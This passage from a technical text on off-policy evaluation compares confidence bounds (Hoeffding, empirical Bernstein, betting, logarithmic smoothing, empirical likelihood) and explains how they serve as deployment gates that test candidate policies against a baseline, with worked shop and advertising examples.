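More data does not eliminate the relative gap between the last two columns. According to *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025), the empirical Bernstein radius, multiplied by √n, approaches σ√(2 ln(4/α)), where σ is the true standard deviation. At 95% that is 2.96σ, against 1.96σ for the normal interval, so the guarantee makes the interval about 51% wider in the limit.

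Student's t interval replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier to allow for the error in estimating s from a small sample. The shop has twelve monthly savings, so the multiplier is 2.20. If their standard deviation is €63, the radius is 2.20 × 63/√12, or €40, compared with €36 from the normal formula. Hoeffding's inequality is useless here because its interval is too wide. If a monthly saving could lie anywhere between −€1,000 and €1,000, the Hoeffding radius would be €784, and the empirical Bernstein radius would be even larger.

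The bootstrap estimates the spread by resampling. The analyst draws n records from the log at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, and recalculates the estimate. She repeats this perhaps a thousand times and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of the interval. The method is convenient for estimates that are not simple averages, such as those from self-normalised weighting.

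These intervals are approximate because they estimate variation only from the sample. Suppose a candidate saves €1 on 999 records in 1,000 and loses €2,000 on the other one. Its true gain is about −€1 per record. In 37% of logs with 1,000 records, the large loss never appears. Every recorded gain is then €1, s is zero, and the normal, t and bootstrap intervals all shrink to the point €1. The gate would pass a harmful candidate with apparent certainty. On the same log, the empirical Bernstein lower bound is about −€19 and Hoeffding's is −€85. Both bounds are lower because they include the range of possible gains, and so allow for large losses that are missing from the log.

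The shop must therefore choose between an interval too wide to use and one that depends on its twelve months of data including the kinds of bad month that matter. The t interval is reasonable if the manager can rule out a rare disaster on other grounds, for example because the rule caps every order at 15 units.

### Heavy weights

Importance weighting makes the range much larger. If the logging policy chose some actions with a propensity of only 0.01, weights can reach 100, so a reward between 0 and 1 can become a weighted reward as high as 100. With 10,000 records, Hoeffding's radius is about 1.36. The analyst already knew that the value lay between 0 and 1, so she learns nothing from this interval. Reducing the radius to 0.1 would take 1.8 million records.

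The empirical Bernstein bound helps if large weights are rare. Suppose a website's logging policy gave the candidate's choice a propensity of 0.5 in 99% of situations and 0.01 in the rest, and that half of all visitors click whatever they see. The candidate's true value is 0.5, and the weighted rewards have a standard deviation of 1.11. The radius is now 0.135. About three quarters of that comes from the range term, which depends on the largest possible weighted reward, 100, even though only one record in 20,000 has it on average.

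Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, dealt with this by cutting off the large values. They replace each weighted reward with Yᵢ = min(wᵢrᵢ, c) and apply the empirical Bernstein bound to the Y's, whose range is only c:

L = Ȳ − s_Y × √(2 ln(4/α)/n) − 7c ln(4/α) / (3(n − 1)).

Cutting off non-negative numbers cannot raise their mean, so a lower bound on the mean of the Y's is also a lower bound on the candidate's value. In the website example, a cutoff of 2 lowers the mean from 0.5 to 0.495 but raises the lower bound from 0.365 to 0.467. The analyst must choose the cutoff c without looking at the records used to calculate the bound. Thomas and colleagues chose c using one twentieth of the log and calculated the bound from the rest.

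Their tests show how much this matters for long sequences, where the weights multiply. One test used 100,000 recorded attempts, of up to 20 steps each, at a simulated task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000, and empirical Bernstein gave −129,703. An older bound by Anderson, which depends on the largest value observed rather than the largest possible, gave 0.055. The bound with the cutoff was 0.154.

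They also evaluated an advertising policy in a simulator fitted to data from a large company's website. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086. The lower bound for the new policy was 0.077 with 2 million simulated visitors, just above the old policy's value, and 0.0803 with 5 million. Because clicks were rare, it took millions of records, even with the better bound, to certify that a policy 12% better than the old one was an improvement.

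### Bounds from betting

Much of the recent work derives intervals from an imaginary game. To test whether the true mean could be some number m, a gambler starts with €1 and bets on each record in turn, so that her wealth is multiplied by

1 + ℓᵢ(Xᵢ − m),

where she chooses ℓᵢ before seeing Xᵢ and never risks more than she has. If the mean really is m, her expected wealth stays at €1 whatever her strategy. By Markov's inequality, she finishes with €40 or more with probability at most 1/40. The analyst rules out every m at which the gambler reaches that target. One gambler who bets on high values gives the lower end of a 95% interval, and another who bets on low values gives the upper end.

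For example, suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and the gambler tests m = 0.5 by betting 40% of her wealth on a 1 every time. After thirteen 1s and a single 0, she has 1.4¹³ × 0.6, or about €48, so the analyst can rule out a mean of 0.5.

A better strategy gives a narrower interval. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, proved that a betting interval is narrower in large samples than the existing empirical Bernstein intervals. Voráček and Orabona improve on such strategies when the sample size is fixed, as it is for a log. Hoeffding's interval corresponds to a gambler who keeps betting by the same rule even after reaching her target, and may then lose the money again. Voráček and Orabona's gambler recalculates her stake before each record, using the number of records left and the factor by which her wealth must still grow, and stops once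 she reaches the target. They prove that this change never makes Hoeffding's interval wider and sometimes makes it narrower. The resulting interval depends on the order of the records, so the analyst has to fix the order in advance.

For weighted rewards that have no useful upper limit, the gambler can bet only on high values. A fixed strategy of this kind gives a lower bound that Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, reached by another route. Choose a positive number λ in advance. Since the expectation of 1 + λwr is 1 + λV, the product over all records of

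(1 + λwᵢrᵢ) / (1 + λV)

has an expectation of 1. Markov's inequality and a little algebra then give

L = (exp(A) − 1)/λ, where A = (1/n) × [Σ ln(1 + λwᵢrᵢ) − ln(2/α)].

The logarithm shrinks large values much more than small ones. With λ = 0.03, a weighted reward of 2 counts as 1.94 and a weighted reward of 100 counts as 46. Sakhi and colleagues work with costs, so they write their formula as an upper bound on cost. For a simpler version of their bound, they also show that the usual practice of clipping the weight alone is optimal only if rewards are 0 or 1. Otherwise the analyst should clip the product of weight and reward, as Thomas and colleagues did.

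The analyst still has to choose λ. Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, remove that choice by spreading the initial €1 over all possible fixed stakes. The total is then at least the best stake's winnings divided by a factor that grows slowly with the number of records (about 177 for 10,000 records). The resulting bound is somewhat lower than the one the best λ would have given.

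The next table shows the results of these methods for the website example, where the true value is 0.5. The figures are for a log in which each kind of record appears as often as expected, and each bound is the lower end of a 95% interval.

| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −0.86 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.365 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 0.01 | 0.458 |
| Betting, stakes spread as in Ryu and colleagues | 0.461 |
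| Empirical Bernstein with a cutoff of 2 | 0.467 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 0.03 | 0.474 |
| Normal approximation | 0.478 |

The cutoff of 2 and the λ of 0.03 are close to the best possible choices, which an analyst could make only if she knew the true distribution. The simple rule λ = 1/√n would give her a λ of 0.01. Once she has dealt with the large weights, the choice among the guaranteed methods changes the bound by less than 0.02, whereas ignoring the large weights worsens the bound by about 0.1.

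Ryu and colleagues prove that their bound approaches the true value at a rate set by the standard deviation of the weighted rewards. Earlier guarantees depended on the average squared weighted reward, which can be large even when the weighted rewards vary little. If every weighted reward were between 0.9 and 1.1, the average square would be about 1 and the variance at most 0.01. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) identifies a related weakness in the version of the 2024 bound used for training policies, because the term that stands in for the variance does not vanish even if the logging policy was already the best.

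Ryu and colleagues tested whether their betting bound picks better policies. They trained 48 policies on each of three classification datasets, using six methods with eight settings each. They selected the policy with the highest lower bound and repeated this 50 times for each of three log sizes. On 1% of the handwritten-digit data, the policies chosen by betting improved on a simple baseline by 44% on average, compared with 41% for empirical Bernstein and 35% for logarithmic smoothing. Across the nine combinations of dataset and log size, betting had the highest average in five and was never significantly worse than the best. The original empirical Bernstein bound often did nearly as well. The experiment measured the quality of the chosen policies, not how often the bounds held.

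Each of the lower bounds for non-negative rewards also gives an upper bound when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The analyst replaces each reward r with 1 − r, calculates a lower bound L′ for the new reward, and uses U = 1 − L′ as the upper bound. This works because a policy's expected value of 1 − r is 1 − V.

### Intervals that use the sum of the weights

The methods above do not use the fact that the weights should average 1. Self-normalised weighting uses it, but its estimate is not an average of independent terms, so the standard bounds do not apply.

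A rough guide to its precision is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size, n_eff, is the number of records from the candidate policy that would be about as informative as the weighted log. The eight emails in the previous section have an effective size of only 2.6, because one weight of 5 outweighs the rest. Since n_eff varies from log to log, substituting it for n in Hoeffding's formula does not give a valid interval.

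Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derived a valid lower bound from the Efron-Stein inequality, which limits an estimate's variance by how much the estimate changes when one record is redrawn:

L = B × (V̂ − ε) − √(ln(4/α)/2n).

Here V̂ is the self-normalised estimate. The allowance ε grows with the sum of the squares of each record's share of the total weight. If the candidate and the logging policy are the same, every share is 1/n and that sum is small. The factor B, which is at most 1, corrects for the bias of self-normalising. The last term accounts for the chance that the log contains an unusual mix of situations. With 10,000 records, it lowers the bound by about 0.015, no matter how even the weights are.

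To find B and ε, the analyst simulates redrawing the logging policy's actions. This requires the policy's probability for every action in every logged situation, whereas plain weighting requires only the probability of the action taken. The proof also assumes that exactly one action in each situation earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. That fits classification with one correct label, but not the shop's emails, since either offer can lead to a purchase.

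Kuzborskij and colleagues compared four such bounds on 100 artificial logs, each with 10,000 records and an effective size of 655. All four bounds were below the true value in every log at every requested error rate, so they were more cautious than necessary. The Efron-Stein bound was considerably closer to the true value than the others at error rates of 10% or less. In a second test, they used the bounds to choose the best of three policies. With 5,000 records, selecting by the Efron-Stein bound gave an average reward of 1.00, compared with 0.71 for an empirical Bernstein bound on smoothed weights and 0.90 for a doubly robust estimate without any bound.

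Empirical likelihood takes a different approach to the constraint on the weights. Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro (2019), in *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits*, consider every distribution of weights and rewards in which the average weight is exactly 1. For each possible value v of the candidate policy, they find the distribution that gives this value and makes the log as likely as possible. The 95% interval contains every v for which

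(highest log-likelihood overall) − (highest log-likelihood given v) ≤ 1.92.

A value v is in the interval if some distribution with that value makes the log at least about 15% as likely as the best distribution does. The cutoff of 1.92 is half the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution, and it becomes exact only as the log grows without limit. Because the distributions may include an extreme weight that the log does not contain, the lower bound stays below 1 even if every recorded reward is 1.

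Karampatziakis and colleagues calculated 2,400 intervals at a nominal 95%, using 40 classification datasets.

| Interval | Coverage | Median width relative to empirical likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical likelihood | 97.5% | 1 |
| Normal | 91.2% | 0.99 |
| Binomial | 99.6% | 2.89 |

The binomial interval randomly rounds each weight to zero or the largest possible weight and each reward to 0 or 1, which gives it a guarantee for any sample size but discards information. On these data, the empirical-likelihood interval contained the true value more often than the normal interval, at about the same width. But on artificial logs, Kuzborskij and colleagues later found that the empirical-likelihood lower bound was close to the true value on average but exceeded it too often at small error rates. Both results are possible because the interval's coverage is guaranteed only in the limit of large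 samples, so a gate that uses it needs a coverage check on data like the shop's own.

### The difference between two policies

A deployment gate needs an interval for the gain, and building it from separate intervals for the candidate and the baseline is usually a mistake. In the shop, each rule's monthly cost has a standard deviation of €200, so the t interval for its average over twelve months has a radius of €127. The two intervals overlap unless the averages differ by more than €254. Most of the variation the rules share cancels in the monthly savings, so the t interval for the average savings has a radius of only €40.

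The same idea works for importance weighting. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, estimate the gain by averaging

Xᵢ = [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) − π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)]/pᵢ × rᵢ,

where π is the candidate, π₀ the baseline and pᵢ the propensity. The variance of this estimate is

Var(V̂(π)) + Var(V̂(π₀)) − 2 Cov(V̂(π), V̂(π₀)).

If the covariance is more than half the baseline's variance, the interval for the gain is narrower than the interval for the candidate's value alone. This tends to happen when the two policies usually make the same choice, because a record on which they agree adds zero to the estimated gain.

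Suppose a coin toss chose between two actions for each of 10,000 logged records, half of all visitors click, and the candidate disagrees with the baseline in 2% of situations. The normal interval for either policy's value has a radius of 0.017, so the estimates would have to differ by 0.034 before the intervals separated. The interval for the difference between the two values has a radius of 0.004.

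Pairing helps much less if the policies often disagree. In the shop's email example, the candidate has a true gain of €1.90 per customer. With 800 records, the radius for its value alone is €3.03 and the radius for the paired gain is €2.87, which is still too wide to show an improvement. Jeunen and Ustimenko also derive a constant β to subtract from every reward, which leaves the expected difference unchanged. The best β is

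β\* = E[d²r]/E[d²], where d = [π(a | x) − π₀(a | x)]/p.

For the emails, β\* is €27.93, and subtracting it cuts the radius to €0.52. A typical 95% interval would then run from about €1.40 to €2.40, and the candidate would pass a gate set at zero.

In one of Jeunen and Ustimenko's simulations, the true difference was only 0.005. Separate intervals overlapped in every setting, but paired intervals could detect the difference. Jeunen and Ustimenko also trained two policies for a short-video platform by maximising lower bounds. In live tests, the policy trained on the paired bound raised the target metric by 0.14% to 0.32%, against 0.04% to 0.27% for the other. Those ranges overlap, and the tests had different numbers of users (14.8 million and 6.4 million), so the results are only weak evidence that the paired bound was better.

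Paired differences can be negative, which complicates the guaranteed bounds. A lower bound stays valid when large gains are cut off, but it may not when large losses are. If the logging policy was the baseline, each difference equals (w − 1) × r, which is at least −1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The analyst can then add 1 to every difference, apply the cutoff or the betting bound, and subtract 1 from the result. This does not work if another policy collected the log, because differences can then be as low as −100 with the propensities above.

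### Adding synthetic data

When the log is small, an analyst may want to add records from a simulator. If she mixes them with the real ones, the interval narrows because n is large, but it centres on whatever value the simulator produces.

Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, use real data to correct the simulator, much as doubly robust estimation corrects a reward model, and they split the log into halves in the same way. They run the candidate many times in a simulator fitted to one half. For each real sequence in the other half, they calculate the difference between the reweighted real return and the average simulated return from the same starting state. The estimate is

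V̂ = (average simulated return) + (average of real minus simulated returns).

The analyst calculates a normal interval around the average of the two halves' estimates. Because it is easy to run many simulations, nearly all the remaining variance comes from the second term. The interval is narrower than one from real data alone only if the simulated returns predict the reweighted real ones. A poor simulator widens the interval but does not invalidate it, at least in large samples.

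They tested the method on four problems, including stock control and sepsis treatment. The next table gives the lengths of the 95% intervals for those two.

| Method | Stock control | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Real data, normal interval | 1,930 | 1.58 |
| Real data, bootstrap | 1,982 | 1.48 |
| Real and synthetic data mixed | 55 (missed the true value) | 0.008 (missed the true value) |
| Synthetic data with correction | 1,918 | 1.19 |

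The correction shortened the interval by at least a fifth for sepsis but by less than 1% for stock control. The stock-control interval was 1,918 long, which is of little use when the true value is about −429. For a real hospital dataset, the ordinary bootstrap gave a shorter interval than the new method. Over 25 or 50 repetitions per problem, the corrected intervals contained the true value 96% to 98% of the time. Mandyam and colleagues suggest calculating both the corrected and bootstrap intervals and using the narrower one. This is risky for a deployment gate because a sample sometimes understates the variance by chance, making the interval too narrow, and choosing the narrower interval favours such cases.

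The paper's second method estimates a policy's value from a particular starting state, such as a given stage of a disease. It uses conformal prediction, which sets an interval from the quantiles of past prediction errors, here the differences between real and simulated returns. In the stock-control problem, its interval was 5,532 long, against 8,550 for an earlier conformal method. The method's coverage was 92% in two of the four problems. Mandyam and colleagues attribute the shortfall to an approximation in the weights, though with so few repetitions it could also be chance.

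### Combining several estimates

An analyst who has calculated plain, self-normalised and doubly robust estimates from one log might be tempted to report the one with the narrowest interval. Jeunen (2025), in *Meta Off-Policy Estimation*, combines them instead. If v is the list of estimates, Σ the matrix of their variances and covariances, and 1 a column of ones, the combination with the lowest variance is

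V̂ = (1ᵀΣ⁻¹v)/(1ᵀΣ⁻¹1), with variance 1/(1ᵀΣ⁻¹1).

The confidence interval is the usual one based on the normal distribution. If the input estimates are unbiased and their covariances are correct, the combined estimate is at least as precise as the most precise input.

Suppose two estimates of a policy's value are €20 and €22, with standard errors of €2 and €3 and a correlation of 0.9. The formula gives them weights of 1.64 and −0.64, so the combined estimate is €18.73, with a standard error of €1.76. This is lower than both inputs because their errors tend to be in the same direction and the second estimate's error tends to be larger, so when the second estimate is higher than the first, both are probably too high.

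On one campaign in a public log of recommendations from the retailer ZOZOTOWN, Jeunen's combined interval was 47% as wide as the best single interval, a reduction that would otherwise take more than four times as many records. The improvement was smaller for the other campaigns. Because the comparison used a single log, it measures the interval's width but not how often such intervals contain the true value.

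The method depends on unbiased inputs. In the example above, if the second estimate were €3 too high on average, the combined estimate would be about €1.90 too low, and its stated standard error would not change. In Jeunen's simulations, one reward model had a small bias. With more than about a million records, its interval became very narrow around the wrong value, and the combined interval also became overconfident. For the ZOZOTOWN data, Jeunen therefore left out the direct method and combined only estimators that are unbiased, at least in large samples.

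## Lower bounds as a test against the baseline

The gate turns an interval for the gain into a decision by comparing its lower end with a threshold, τ. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The interval covers the true gain, so L(π) ≤ G(π).
2. The lower bound clears the threshold, so L(π) ≥ τ.
3. Therefore the true gain clears the threshold, so G(π) ≥ τ.

The manager can check the second premise by looking at the interval. She cannot check the first, but the method that produced the interval makes it true with a stated probability. A candidate with a true gain below τ can pass only if its lower bound is too high. So, for any such candidate,

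P(π passes) ≤ P(L(π) > G(π)) ≤ α.

This proof works for any policy and any size of log, as long as the interval is valid and the analyst chooses the candidate without looking at the records she tests it on. It concerns the gain under the conditions of the log, so the manager may have to raise τ to allow for different conditions in live use.

Suppose the shop has three new candidates and measures their gains as a share of the current rule's costs. The manager sets τ at 0.02, which is €20 a month if the current rule costs €1,000 a month.

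| Candidate | Estimated gain | 95% interval | Passes at τ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | [0.08, 0.12] | Yes |
| B | 0.09 | [0.03, 0.15] | Yes |
| C | 0.12 | [0.01, 0.23] | No |

C has the highest estimate but fails because the log does not rule out a gain between 0.01 and 0.02. Nearly all of C's interval lies above the threshold, and the log does not show that C is bad. If the estimate stayed at 0.12, about 21% more records would narrow the interval enough for C to pass. A and B both pass. Between them, the two-step rule of Huang and colleagues would pick B for its higher upper bound, while a method that uses the estimate or the lower bound would pick A.

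C's failure also depends on the error rate. A 95% interval usually splits its error evenly between the two ends, so its lower end is too high only 2.5% of the time. A manager willing to accept 5% could use a one-sided bound, which replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 1.64. If C's interval is a normal one, its lower bound then rises to 0.028 and C passes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) recommends plotting the lower bound at every confidence level. C would pass at any one-sided level up to about 96%. The plot shows how narrowly C failed, but the manager has to choose the level before she sees it, because otherwise she could pick one that passes her favourite.

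### Three ways to compare with the baseline

The simplest test compares a lower bound on the candidate's value with a fixed number. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) let the user choose this number, which suits a target that does not come from the data, such as a budget of €950 a month. In their experiments, however, they set it to an estimate of the existing policy's value. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) object in *CSPI-MT* that this ignores the uncertainty in the estimate. If the estimate is too low, a candidate can pass the test even if it is worse than the existing policy.

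Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, allow for the uncertainty in both values. Their algorithm, SEA, trains a new policy while the old one runs, and switches once the new policy's lower bound reaches the old policy's upper bound. Write L_V and U_V for the ends of the interval for a policy's value. If both intervals are correct, then

V(π) ≥ L_V(π) ≥ U_V(π₀) ≥ V(π₀).

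Each interval is wrong with probability at most δ, so the chance of switching to a worse policy is at most 2δ, or 10% in the experiments. This proof has a gap because its interval assumes that the policy was chosen independently of the records, whereas SEA trains and tests the new policy on the same records.

Cho and colleagues instead calculate a lower bound on the difference between the two policies, as Jeunen and Ustimenko do with their paired estimates. The next table compares the three tests with τ = 0 and 95% intervals. The third column uses the shop's twelve months of replayed costs, where the two rules face the same demand. The last column assumes that each policy has separate data and that the candidate is exactly as good as the baseline.

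| Test | Passes if | Estimated saving the shop needs | Chance of passing with separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number, set to the baseline's estimated value | L_V(π) ≥ V̂(π₀) | €127 a month | 8.3% |
| Lower bound against upper bound | L_V(π) ≥ U_V(π₀) | €254 a month | 0.3% |
| Paired gain | L(π) ≥ 0 | €40 a month | 2.5% |

Only the paired test achieves the intended 2.5% chance. Treating the baseline's estimate as a fixed number makes the test too lenient with separate data, because it ignores the error in that estimate, and too strict on shared days, because it ignores the error the two estimates share. SEA's comparison is strict in both cases. It is reasonable only if the analyst has separate intervals and cannot pair the records.

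The paired test can be unreliable when the two policies are nearly identical. *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (2022) derives a normal interval for the difference between two policies, but its proof requires that they not be too close. The paper notes that if they are the same, the difference has zero variance and the normal approximation breaks down.

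The normal lower bound can pass too many candidates with no real gain when the candidate and baseline differ on only a few records. Suppose a candidate changes the result on four of 10,000 records, and each change is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the true gain is zero. If all four changes are +1, the lower bound is just above zero and the candidate passes. This happens 6.25% of the time, rather than the nominal 2.5%. An analyst should therefore check how many records the two policies differ on, as well as the size of the log.

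### Searching and testing on separate records

Often the analyst has no list of candidates and has to search for a policy. Searching the whole log for the policy with the highest lower bound, then using that bound as the test, favours policies that happen to suit those records. Thomas found in preliminary experiments that this approach made far more errors than the test was meant to allow. Even choosing between two policies can double the error rate, because either one could pass by mistake.

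High-confidence policy improvement, the method of Thomas and colleagues, avoids this by testing only one candidate, on records that played no part in choosing it. They put a fifth of the log in a training set and the rest in a test set. The method then has three steps:

1. Search the training set for a single candidate.
2. Calculate a lower bound on that candidate's value from the test set.
3. Return the candidate if the bound is at least the chosen number, ρ. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", which leaves the current policy in place.

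The search takes the coming test into account. For each policy, it predicts the lower bound that the test set would give, by taking the average and spread from the training set but the number of records from the test set. With 200 training records and 800 test records, the predicted radius is about half what the training records alone would give. The search then maximises

score(π) = V̂(π) if the predicted bound is at least ρ, and the predicted bound otherwise.

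It therefore looks for the best policy among those likely to pass or, if there are none, the one closest to passing. A policy with a slightly higher estimate but much more variable results would lose out, as C did.

With a small training set, the search tends to find policies that score very well on that set but then fail the test. To limit this, Thomas and colleagues optionally restrict the search to mixtures of the current policy and a new one. If the current policy takes an action with probability 0.4, an equal mixture keeps that probability between 0.2 and 0.7. They choose the mixing proportion by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the training set and scoring the result on the rest.

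The split widens the final interval, and testing on 80% of the records gives a radius about 12% larger than using the whole log. But the proof holds no matter how the analyst found her candidate, because the test records could not have influenced her choice.

### How the method performed

Thomas and colleagues tried three 95% lower bounds: their guaranteed bound with a cutoff for large values, a t-test, and a bootstrap corrected for skewed data. They call a method "safe" if it uses the guaranteed bound and "semi-safe" if it uses either of the others, which rely on approximations.

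On the hill-climbing car task, no policy change passed the guaranteed bound with 50 recorded attempts. Improvements passed with 900 attempts, or with 400 when the search used cross-validation. The t-test needed less data, and the bootstrap needed the least. With 5,000 attempts, all three versions found an optimal policy.

They also ran the method repeatedly, deploying each policy that passed to collect the next batch of data. With the t-test or the bootstrap and 200 attempts in total, the repeated version reached an average score of 0.70 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 for a single run. Better policies collect more data in the situations that matter for finding further improvements. The repeated version has a weaker guarantee because it reuses earlier test records.

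The repeated version never approved a policy worse than the baseline on a small grid-navigation task or in a simulator of online advertising fitted to a large company's data. On the car task, fewer than 0.6% of its decisions were wrong, and the limit was 5%.

Those low rates do not show that all three bounds were conservative. In a separate test, Thomas and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from a skewed distribution with a known mean. The guaranteed bound was never too high, but the bootstrap bound was too high about 5% of the time. The bootstrap's error rate on the car task was probably so low because most of the policies tested were better than the baseline.

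In his thesis, Thomas gives an advertising example with a smaller improvement. The old policy had a click rate of 0.432% and the new one 0.496%. The data came from 100,000 simulated users, with 90% produced by the old policy and the rest by a random one. The guaranteed 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.447%, which is above the old policy's rate, so the new policy passed.

### Bootstrap bounds in a repeated test

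Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, apply a similar gate to policies that keep training on new data. In each round, they collect new records from the existing policy, retrain the candidate on some of them and use the rest to calculate a bootstrap lower bound. The candidate may go live once this bound exceeds the average result in the log, which the test treats as a fixed number. Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in an earlier version of the study, *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, accept these approximate bounds because guaranteed ones can be too loose to use.

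Abdelwahed and colleagues tested the gate on the car task and on a task of swinging a pendulum upright. Each task had ten rounds of training, and they repeated the whole process 40 times. They compared bounds from three estimators: self-normalised weighting, a simulator fitted to the log, and a self-normalised form of doubly robust estimation.

Whether any candidate passed the gate depended on the estimator. On the car task, one learning method produced a candidate better than the existing policy, and the simulator and doubly robust bounds both detected this by the fourth round. Self-normalised weighting never detected a real improvement on either task. Its lower bound for the car candidate was off from the true value by an average of 49 steps, compared with 8 for the simulator and 6 for doubly robust estimation.

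In Thomas's experiments, by contrast, a version of self-normalised weighting gave the tightest bounds, probably for two reasons. Thomas knew the propensities, whereas Abdelwahed and colleagues had to estimate them from the log. Their candidates could also move far from the existing policy, which makes the weights more uneven. When they trained a candidate to imitate the existing policy, the average miss for self-normalised weighting fell from 49 steps to 29.

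Thomas also found that bounds based on self-normalised weighting can be too high much more than 5% of the time when the log is small and the candidate is worse than the logging policy. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is the logged reward, so on average it equals the logging policy's value. In small logs, the estimate stays close to that value. This does little harm if the candidate has to beat the logging policy, because the estimate is pulled towards the threshold but not past it. But if the manager accepts a small loss and sets the threshold lower, a much worse candidate could pass.

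On the car task, Abdelwahed and colleagues report error rates of at most 5% for most combinations of estimator and learning method, and slightly higher rates for the other two. But 40 repetitions are too few to confirm a 5% rate. A method with a true error rate of 10% would make two or fewer errors in 22% of such experiments.

They then applied the gate to hospital records of 19,418 patients with sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. The lower bound from doubly robust estimation was above the average outcome under the doctors' own treatment, but the bounds from self-normalised weighting and the simulator were not. Nobody knows the learned policy's true value, so the study cannot show which result was right. The researchers also tested the policy 20 times on the same patients, so the stated 5% no longer applies.

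### What a pass means

The gate guarantees that a bad candidate rarely passes, but a large share of the candidates that pass may still be bad. People often assume the guarantee rules this out.

Thomas gives the extreme example of a procedure that ignores the data, returns "No Solution Found" 95% of the time and otherwise returns a random policy. It meets the 5% guarantee because it returns a policy only 5% of the time. But if no policy can reach the user's target, every policy it returns is bad. Thomas renamed high-confidence policy improvement "safe policy improvement" because the old name wrongly implied that an improvement was highly likely. The guarantee is only that, with probability at least 95%, the procedure will return either a good policy or no policy.

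The same thing happens to a lesser degree when good candidates are scarce. In the earlier example of a chain of shops, about 37% of the adopted rules changed nothing. Suppose the chain now tests another 1,000 candidates separately, and only 20 are better than the threshold, each with a 50% chance of passing. The other 980 are at the threshold or just below it, and each has a 5% chance of passing. On average, 10 good candidates and 49 of the others pass, so about 83% of the passes are false.

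This is the worst case for the number of false passes, because a candidate has the full 5% chance of passing only if its true gain is at the threshold. The chance shrinks as the true gain falls further below the threshold. The next table shows how the number of false passes changes as the 980 candidates get worse, assuming normally distributed estimates with a standard error of €10 a month.

| Shortfall of the 980 candidates | Chance that each passes | False passes | False share of all passes | Total monthly loss |
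|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 5% | 49 | 83% | €0 |
| €5 | 1.6% | 16 | 61% | €78 |
| €10 | 0.4% | 4 | 29% | €40 |
| €20 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 1% | €3 |

False passes are most common when they do the least harm. The total loss from them peaks at about €80 a month, when the shortfall is a little over €4. The ten good candidates that pass are together worth about €164 a month above the threshold. In this example, the chain therefore gains more than it loses however far the bad candidates fall below the threshold, even though most of its new rules may be worthless. It would still have introduced dozens of these worthless rules, so if changing a rule costs money, τ should include that cost.

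The chain can limit the false share without knowing how many of its candidates are good. On average, at most 5% of all the candidates it tests can pass falsely. The false share is therefore at most about

0.05 × (number tested) / (number passed).

If 300 of the 1,000 had passed, at most about 17% of the passes would be false. With only 59 passes, the limit is 85%, close to the actual 83%. A low pass rate is therefore a reason to trust the passes less, unless the bad candidates are known to lie well below the threshold.

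### The cost of rejecting good candidates

When the shop rejects a good candidate, it loses the money that rule would have saved. With twelve months of data and a standard deviation of €63 in the monthly savings, a candidate needs a true saving of about €56 a month to have an 80% chance of passing at τ = 0. A rule that saves €20 a month would pass only about 17% of the time. The shop would need about 80 months of records to give that rule an 80% chance of passing.

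Jagerman and colleagues compared SEA with a version that had no bounds and switched as soon as the new policy's estimate was at least as high as the old one's. The delay caused by the bounds reduced SEA's early gains. On a task of classifying newsgroup posts with accurate feedback, the version without bounds had gained 79% more over the baseline than SEA after 10,000 rounds, and 4% more after a million. Neither version ever performed worse than the baseline in any of the experiments.

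The bounds therefore had a drawback and no visible benefit on these tasks. This is to be expected when the candidates start from the existing policy and improve steadily, because few of them are harmful. The result is weaker evidence about a shop whose candidates include ordering the same quantity every day, where a candidate with an estimate slightly above zero could easily cause a real loss.

A system can also fail to improve because the clicks are too noisy to learn a good candidate from. In search-ranking tests where simulated users clicked almost at random, SEA made practically no progress in ten million rounds. The version without bounds did no better, so wide intervals were not the cause. An ordinary online learner, which tries out new rankings on users without any gate, improved greatly on two of the three datasets but performed far worse than the baseline throughout on the third.

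Cho and colleagues argue that existing gates return to the baseline too often because their tests are weak. They propose calculating the bound on the paired gain with doubly robust estimates, using a normal approximation instead of a guaranteed inequality, and testing several promising candidates at once with simultaneous bounds. In experiments on artificial data and on data from a French job-counselling programme, gates with these changes detected more of the real improvements. The advantage was greatest when the allowed error rate was low and the data were noisy.

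Another option is to adopt only part of a candidate. *Policy Learning with Abstention* uses half of the log to find the best-looking policy and all others that perform nearly as well. Where these policies disagree, the log is not enough to determine which choice is right, so the method may leave the decision to an expert or a safe default. It uses the other half of the log to choose among the resulting partial policies. The shop could adopt a new rule for ordinary weekdays, where all the good candidates agree, and keep the current rule before holidays.

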